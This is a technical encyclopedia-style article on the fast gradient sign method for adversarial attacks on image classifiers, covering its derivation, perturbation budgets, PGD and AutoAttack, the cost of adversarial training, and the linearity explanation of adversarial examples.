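# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Single-Step Gradient Attacks

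## Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples: what the reader needs first

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input, usually an image, so that a neural network misclassifies it. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixel values once, then moves every value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, both as an attack and as a fast way to generate altered images for training more robust networks. Stronger attacks that repeat the step many times soon followed. Because the computation needed for an attack, and for training against it, grows with the number of steps, researchers have kept studying how much a single step can do.

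### From pixels to a loss

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each is an integer from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The network turns the list into one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

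$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose true class is $y$. Image classifiers nearly always use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and ship are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog.

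Most experiments on single-step attacks use one of five datasets:

- MNIST: grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, as LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe it in *The MNIST Database*.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the details).
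- CIFAR-100: as many images of the same size, but in 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class.
- Tiny-ImageNet: 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*.
- ImageNet: the photographs behind the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, more than 1.2 million of them in 1,000 classes by the count in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

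### Two gradients of the same loss

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ depends on the network's weights $\theta$, the image $x$ and the label $y$. During training, the images stay fixed. An optimizer averages the weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, over a batch of images and shifts the weights a little in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixel values. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel value. An entry is positive if slightly increasing that value would raise the loss, and negative if slightly decreasing it would. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer backwards from the loss, can compute either the weight gradient or the input gradient.

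For cross-entropy, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient out in terms of the logits. In compact form it is a weighted sum over the classes:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. A step along this gradient lowers the true class's score and raises the rival scores, with most weight on the rivals that already have some probability. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is close to 0. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the gradient can then round to exactly zero, leaving it with neither a positive nor a negative sign.

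Croce and Hein demonstrated this on another group's CIFAR-10 model. Its input gradient was zero at almost every coordinate, and a standard gradient attack had little effect. They then divided all the logits by a constant, which does not change any predicted class, and the same attack lowered the measured robustness considerably. The model had appeared robust largely because of the scale of its outputs.

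### Adversarial examples and the budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image changed almost imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it. They posed the search as the optimization problem of finding the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$, measured by Euclidean length, for which the network assigns $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that evaluates the gradient many times in succession. They also had to search for the constant that balances the size of the change against the loss.

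The procedure was slow, but with it Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network. Random noise lowers accuracy far less. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into training, with some benefit, but according to Goodfellow and colleagues, the amount of computation L-BFGS needed made it difficult to experiment much with the idea.

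People use the term "adversarial" somewhat loosely. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, apply it to every image that an attack produces, but note that none of their methods guarantees that the network will misclassify the image.

Computing an input gradient requires access to the network, which a white-box attacker has. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines this attacker as having unrestricted knowledge, including the weights and training data. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker when they test a defence, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the weights leak.

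A test also needs a limit on how far the attacker may change the image. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, sets that limit under some measure of distance, and two measures dominate. For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. Under an L∞ budget of $\epsilon$, every value can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the allowed images fill a box around the original. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length. Under an L2 budget the allowed images fill a ball, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

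The most common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Some papers write this budget as $\epsilon = 8$, in pixel units, or as 0.031. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$.

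Conversions between L2 and L∞ radii are rough. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) equates an L2 radius of 3 on ImageNet with an L∞ radius of 2/255. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 2/255 does give an L2 distance of 3.04. But an L2 radius of 3 also lets an attacker change nine values from fully dark to fully bright, which the L∞ limit forbids.

The mathematics does not determine the right budget, but the aim is a change too small to alter what a person sees. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 pixel units or less in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier.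 For MNIST, whose images are mostly black and white, they used a budget of 0.3, much larger than 8/255.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as the minimization of the average *worst* loss within the budget. With $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

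The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimization. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch, the training program attacks the current network, computes the weight gradient at the attacked images and updates the weights. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed.

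Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, shows that under two conditions the weight gradient at an attacked image is the right one to follow, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The loss must be smooth, and the inner search must find a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

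If the inner maximum is small, no allowed perturbation can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. But an attack may not find the worst allowed perturbation, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the inner maximum. Even if a weak attack finds a point with low loss, the loss may be high at a nearby point in the same box. Whether single-step adversarial training works depends on how close one step gets to the maximum, and on whether it stays close as the weights adapt.

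### The basic iterative method, PGD and AutoAttack

FGSM approaches the inner problem with one step, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Kurakin and colleagues extended it in the obvious way, with several smaller steps and a new gradient at each. Their basic iterative method, with step size $\alpha$ and $K$ steps, is:

```
x_adv = x
repeat K times:
    g = input gradient of the loss at x_adv
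    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
    clip each value of x_adv to within ε of its value in x,
        and to the valid pixel range
```

They used steps of one pixel unit. At a budget of 8, their rule for the number of steps gives ten, two more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the box.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, differs at the start:

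```
x_adv = x + u, with each value of u drawn at random from [−ε, ε]
repeat K times:
    g = input gradient of the loss at x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
    project x_adv back onto the allowed set
```

For an L∞ budget, the projection is the same clipping as before. The "descent" in PGD's name refers to decreasing the negative loss, which means the attack increases the loss. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14 units, so the projection is often needed to keep the change within the budget. A tester can also restart PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network.

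The loss has many separate peaks inside the box, so PGD might get stuck on a low one and solve the inner problem poorly. To check, Mądry and colleagues took individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at different places but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. All the runs could still have missed a rare, much higher peak.

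Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, means little unless the attack and the budget are stated. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Each of these three figures is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against a better attacker with the same budget.

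Croce and Hein's AutoAttack adds to PGD a step size that adjusts itself, a second loss function unaffected by the scale of the logits, and two other kinds of attack, one of which (Square Attack) uses no gradients. It needs no tuning for each new model. It was tested on more than 50 published classifiers, and for all but two it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. It is still in use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it and describes it as a popular benchmark.

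### Counting the cost in passes

Running the network is the main computational load in both training and attacks. A forward pass computes the loss from an image, and a backward pass computes a gradient from the loss. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch to get the weight gradient. Each attack step needs another pair to get the input gradient at the current point. Training against a $K$-step attack therefore takes $K + 1$ pairs, $K$ for the attack and one for the weights, which is the count Shafahi and colleagues give. Single-step training takes two pairs and PGD-7 training takes eight.

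$K$-step training takes about $K + 1$ times as long as ordinary training, counting the weight update. It is sometimes described as $K$ times slower, including in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which leaves out the weight update. The difference is small for large $K$, but at $K = 1$ it would mean that single-step training takes no longer than ordinary training. Elsewhere, the same paper counts an epoch of FGSM training (one run through the dataset) as two epochs of ordinary training, which agrees with $K + 1$.

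The count in pairs somewhat overstates the cost of the attack. During an attack the program does not need the weight gradient, so its backward pass does about half the work. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts an ordinary training iteration at about three forward passes' worth of computation and an attack step at about two. On those figures $K$-step training costs $(2K + 3)/3$ times as much as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues timed their CIFAR-100 runs, and the measured ratios fall between the two estimates:

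| Training | Forward-backward pairs per batch | Finer estimate (ordinary = 1) | Measured time, Shafahi and colleagues (ordinary = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 (811 minutes) |
| Single-step | 2 | 1.7 | not in this comparison |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

On either estimate, moving from PGD-7 to a single step reduces computation by a factor of three to four. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports 80 million backward passes for training a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7 and 20 million for single-step training.

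That is the difference between days and hours on a small dataset, and on ImageNet it could determine who was able to do the work. Shafahi and colleagues note that the two teams that had trained ImageNet networks against multi-step attacks by 2019 used 53 and 128 graphics processors.

This reduction in computation is the main reason single-step attacks still matter, long after better attacks replaced them for testing. It is useful only if the faster training also protects against attacks with more steps, and that protection sometimes disappears abruptly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026), an attempt at fast adversarial training, keeps plain FGSM training as a baseline despite this failure, to show whether newer methods avoid it.

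## Deriving the fast gradient sign step

FGSM replaces the loss near the image with a linear approximation and solves the inner maximization exactly for that approximation. It doesn't need to search because a formula gives the perturbation that most increases a linear function inside a box.

### The step under an L∞ budget

Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss as

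$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta = L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so only the sum matters. The L∞ budget requires $-\epsilon \le \delta_i \le \epsilon$ for each pixel value. Since each $\delta_i$ appears in one term of the sum and has its own limits, every pixel value is a separate small problem:

- If $g_i > 0$, the product $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = +\epsilon$, where it equals $\epsilon g_i$.
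- If $g_i < 0$, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\epsilon$, where it equals $\epsilon |g_i|$.
- If $g_i = 0$, every choice gives zero. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, set $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$, which leaves the value unchanged.

Putting the coordinates back together gives the perturbation and the estimated rise in the loss:

$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top\delta^* = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

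Here $\|g\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. The attacked image is $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which is the formula Goodfellow and colleagues published.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits each input value separately. Moving one value by the full $\epsilon$ does not reduce how far the others can move, so even a value with a tiny gradient should move that far. The sizes still affect how much the loss rises, but they don't affect the step. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant therefore leaves the step unchanged, unless rounding turns small entries into zeros.

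Leaving out the sign function gives a different attack. The formula in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) adds $\epsilon$ times the raw gradient. The size of this step is proportional to that of the gradient, so an image that the network classifies with great confidence would hardly change.

The derivation so far uses the gradient at the original image. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) derives a condition for the true worst perturbation. For an L∞ budget, assuming the maximum lies at a corner of the box, the condition is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))$. This gradient is taken at the *perturbed* image, so it is unknown until the perturbation is found. FGSM's perturbation meets the condition if no entry of the gradient changes sign between the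 two images. When the loss curves enough for signs to change, one step can miss the worst perturbation.

### Other budgets and the dual norm

Under an L2 budget, which all the values share, the coordinates no longer separate. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, settles this case with the Cauchy inequality, which limits the product to

$$g^\top\delta \le \|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\|g\|_2 .$$

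A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that points along the gradient reaches the limit:

$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g^\top\delta^* = \epsilon\|g\|_2 .$$

This step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries. Chan proves the L∞ case the same way, using Hölder's inequality, $g^\top\delta \le \|g\|_1\|\delta\|_\infty$.

Both results are instances of one rule. Every norm has a dual norm, defined as the largest product that a perturbation of size at most 1 can achieve:

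$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} g^\top\delta .$$

Scaling the perturbation up to size $\epsilon$ scales the product too, so the best first-order gain is always $\epsilon\|g\|_*$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the rule in this form. The L2 norm is its own dual and the L1 norm is the dual of the L∞ norm, as *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) sets out. More generally, the dual of the $L_p$ norm is the $L_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and Lyu and colleagues give the best step for any $p$ between 1 and infinity:

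$$\delta^*_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)} .$$

As $p$ grows, the exponent goes to zero and every ratio raised to it goes to 1, so only the signs remain. At $p = 2$, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the L2 step. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and every entry except the largest shrinks to zero, so the whole budget goes to the most sensitive value. If several values tie for the largest gradient, any split of the budget among them works equally well, according to *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019).

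To compare the three fairly, the budgets have to match. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) sets them to the L2 and L1 sizes of a perturbation that changes all $n$ values by $\epsilon$, namely $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ and $\epsilon n$. For an input of only three values with gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best steps are:

| Norm | Matched budget | Best step | First-order gain |
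|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.071 |
| L2 | 0.173 | (0.161, −0.064, 0.003) | 0.093 |
| L1 | 0.3 | (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.150 |

The third value has almost no influence on the loss, yet the L∞ step moves it as far as it moves the first. The L∞ gain is smaller than the L2 and L1 gains because the matched L2 and L1 budgets allow every perturbation in the L∞ box and others outside it.

On real images, the L1 step cannot put the whole perturbation on one value. For an image with 150,528 values and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the matched L1 budget is about 1,054, but a value between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1. "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" therefore moves the most sensitive values to their minimum or maximum, one after another, until the budget runs out.

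### Clipping to valid pixel values

The L∞ step can run into the same limit. Adding 0.03 to a pixel value of 0.99 gives 1.02, which is outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so the attack program usually clips the result back to that range. The cleverhans library, which Papernot and colleagues describe, lets the user switch on clipping.

Clipping gives the exact solution of the linearized problem once the pixel range is added as a constraint, as Chan's derivation shows. Each value then has to lie between $\max(x_i - \epsilon, 0)$ and $\min(x_i + \epsilon, 1)$. The coordinates are still independent, and a linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. Clipping $x_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ puts the value at that end.

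Clipping reduces the gain to the sum of $|g_i|$ times the size of the actual change in each value. This matters most on MNIST, where many pixel values are exactly 0. When the gradient at such a pixel is negative, the step would take its value below 0, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score $w^\top x$ to explain how invisible changes can have a large effect. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$.

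A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.01, with mixed signs, and $\epsilon = 0.007$. Each value then contributes $0.007 \times 0.01 = 0.00007$ to the score, and together they contribute

$$0.00007 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5 .$$

In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of 10.5 raises a score from −5 to 5.5 and the probability of the positive class from 0.7% to 99.6%. A smaller shift would also change the predicted class, since the score only has to cross zero. The smallest L∞ change that brings a linear score to zero is the absolute score divided by $\|w\|_1$, which here is $5 / 1{,}505 \approx 0.0033$.

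Now give each value a change of the same size but a random sign. The contributions are still 0.00007 each, but they mostly cancel. Their average total is zero, and the standard deviation of the total is

$$0.00007 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.027 .$$

A typical random perturbation moves the score by about 0.03, to −4.97 or −5.03. The aligned perturbation moves it 388 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs when all weights have the same magnitude. In general it is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is smaller when the weights differ in size (about 310 for normally distributed weights).

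Since random noise hardly changes the score, training on noisy images gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this as a control on MNIST. A network trained with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. A network trained with noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ misclassified 90.4%.

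The shift $\epsilon m n$ grows linearly with the number of inputs $n$ only if the average weight magnitude $m$ stays the same, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that it usually does not. Networks normally start training with weights of variance $1/n$, which keeps the signal at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the aligned perturbation shifts the score by about $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For 150,528 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the shift is 2.7 instead of 10.5. A perturbation with random signs also has a smaller effect, about 0.007, so the aligned shift is still 388 times as large. Deep networks are only approximately linear, so this account of linear scores may not explain their errors.

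### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a two-class model with a linear score. With labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, it sets the probability of the positive class to $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Call $m = y(w^\top x + b)$ the margin (from here on $m$ has this meaning). It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The cross-entropy loss is

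$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-m}\right),$$

and its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -y\,\sigma(-m)\,w .$$

Because $\sigma(-m)$ is always positive, the sign of the gradient is $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, whatever the image. Adding $\epsilon$ times this to the input changes the margin to

$$y\left(w^\top x - \epsilon\, y\, w^\top \mathrm{sign}(w) + b\right) = m - \epsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

since $y^2 = 1$ and $w^\top\mathrm{sign}(w) = \|w\|_1$. By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation in the box can lower the margin further. The loss always rises when the margin falls, so FGSM has found the true maximum. Substituting the new margin into the loss solves the inner problem of adversarial training in closed form:

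$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_1}\right).$$

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses this expression without the constant $b$. In the version that Goodfellow and colleagues printed, the label $y$ also multiplies $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is correct for $y = +1$ but would make the attack lower the loss for $y = -1$.

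The step is exact here, but the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is not. With a margin of 2 and $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 3$, the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31, whereas the linear approximation predicts a rise to only 0.48. The estimate is too low because the loss curves upwards as the margin falls, but this curvature does not change which direction is worst.

With three or more classes, this guarantee fails even for a linear model. The input gradient is a weighted sum of the classes' weight vectors, with weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. Those probabilities change as the input moves, so the signs of the gradient can change too. The worst perturbation is still at a corner of the box, because the loss is convex in the input, but it may not be the corner FGSM reaches.

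### Compared with L1 weight decay

The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ resembles L1 weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small by adding $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the training loss. The difference is that the adversarial term sits inside the logarithm. With $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 3$ and a weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ equal to $\epsilon$, the two penalties on one training example are:

| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Added by the attack | Added by L1 weight decay |
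|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong) | 2.13 | 2.88 | 3 |
| 2 (right) | 0.13 | 1.19 | 3 |
| 10 (right, very confident) | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 3 |

The adversarial penalty is almost the full 3 on an example that the model gets wrong and nearly disappears on one that it gets right with a wide margin, while weight decay adds the same penalty in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. Lyu and colleagues likewise expect that perturbation along the gradient will not over-regularize a model that is already doing well. But the penalty disappears only if the model can reach wide margins, and if the model is too simple to fit the data, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

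Goodfellow and colleagues argue that weight decay overstates the damage even more in larger models. With many classes, it treats each class's score as though an attacker could perturb it separately, but a real attacker must use one perturbation for all of them. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

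The two penalties also differ when a linear model can separate the training classes perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. Weight decay ensures a finite solution for any positive $\lambda$. Adversarial training does so only if the adversary's budget is large enough that the attacked data are no longer separable, which is why *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) describes it as the weaker regularization.

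If the attacked data remain separable, the weights keep growing. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any constant step size, gradient descent on the adversarial loss makes their direction converge to the one with the widest margin over all the attacked points. This direction differs from the one ordinary training finds. Convergence is very slow, with an error that shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps.

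Linear regression behaves similarly. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) compares L∞ adversarial training with the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, and finds that both produce sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero. But when there are more parameters than data points, adversarial training fits the training data exactly for every budget below a certain threshold, whereas the lasso approaches an exact fit only as its penalty goes to zero.

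### The attack results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on several kinds of network, none of them trained to resist it. Some were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The table gives the networks' error rates on FGSM images and, where the paper reports it, their average confidence in their wrong answers.

| Model | Data and budget | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
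|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST, 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| MP-DBM, a generative model | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| Shallow RBF network, confident only near stored points | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
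| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered digits. Because the step is exact for this model, no other attack with the same budget could have produced more errors. For the other models, the error rates under attack are only lower limits on what a better attack could produce.

The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full pixel range, much larger than the 8/255 now common for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels mean little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. For CIFAR-10, preprocessing had given the data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation and does not convert directly into pixel units.

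"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" shows a single example for ImageNet and reports no error rate. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the same year, changed its classification of a photograph after a step of $\epsilon = 0.007$. On that network's input scale, this is the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

These results are out of date, because networks trained against attacks, such as the one Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, do much better. Later tests on undefended networks showed how poorly the first-order gain predicts the effect of a large step. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, cite ImageNet experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in which FGSM caused error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 pixel units. By the formula $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, a budget sixteen times as large should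 raise the loss sixteen times as much, yet the error rate varied by only six percentage points over this range.

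## Does linearity explain why the step works?

FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear function. Deep networks are not linear, but the step still fools them. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a clue to why adversarial examples exist, and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

At the time, most speculation attributed adversarial examples to nonlinearity. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks creates improbable pockets of adversarial examples. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the real numbers almost never hits even though they lie arbitrarily close to every real number. If so, it would be odd for a single gradient at the original image to lead into a pocket so reliably.

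### The argument of 2014

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an input has many values, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in a linear score.
2. Trained networks behave almost linearly near their inputs.
3. So linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues' first reason for thinking that networks behave almost linearly was that people design them that way. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, is popular because near-linear behaviour makes a network easier to train. On this view, the same behaviour also makes the network easy to fool. They tried using quadratic units to avoid this problem, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high training error.

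They also traced the ten class scores of a maxout network as they moved a single MNIST image, a 4, along its FGSM direction. The scores looked piecewise linear in $\epsilon$, and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of step sizes instead of appearing in isolated pockets. This evidence comes from one image on one network and was judged by eye.

Their other evidence comes from transfer, in which an image that fools one model also fools another. This happens often, and both models often assign the image the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, and therefore make the same mistakes. To test this, they made FGSM images against a maxout network and tried the ones that fooled it on softmax regression, which is linear, and on an RBF network, which gives confident predictions only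 near stored points.

| Models compared | Same class, all images that fooled the maxout network | Same class, only where both models err |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression and maxout | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF and maxout | 16.0% | 54.3% |
| RBF and softmax regression | not reported | 53.6% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the share of these images that also fooled the other model, about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the RBF network. Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong classes would agree 11% of the time, so 84.6% is high. But the RBF network, which is not linear, still agrees with the maxout network on more than half of their shared mistakes. It agrees with softmax regression about as often, and Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from this that the RBF network behaves partly linearly. A simpler possible explanation is that a 4 looks more like a 9 than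 like a 0, so any reasonable classifier pushed away from "4" would tend to choose "9". Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linearity accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

### Do many small changes suffice?

The premise about linear scores is arithmetically correct. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute what follows from it. The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, but the score it has to overturn grows by the same factor if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions.

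One experiment tested whether extra input dimensions make a linear classifier easier to attack. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, was trained to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, once on the original 28 by 28 images and once on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.164 and 0.155 respectively, so the extra dimensions hardly helped the attacker.

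Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size. The L1 norm of the input gradient, which determines to first order how much an L∞ attack of a given size raises the loss, grew with the square root of the number of input values, and the networks became more vulnerable as it grew. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

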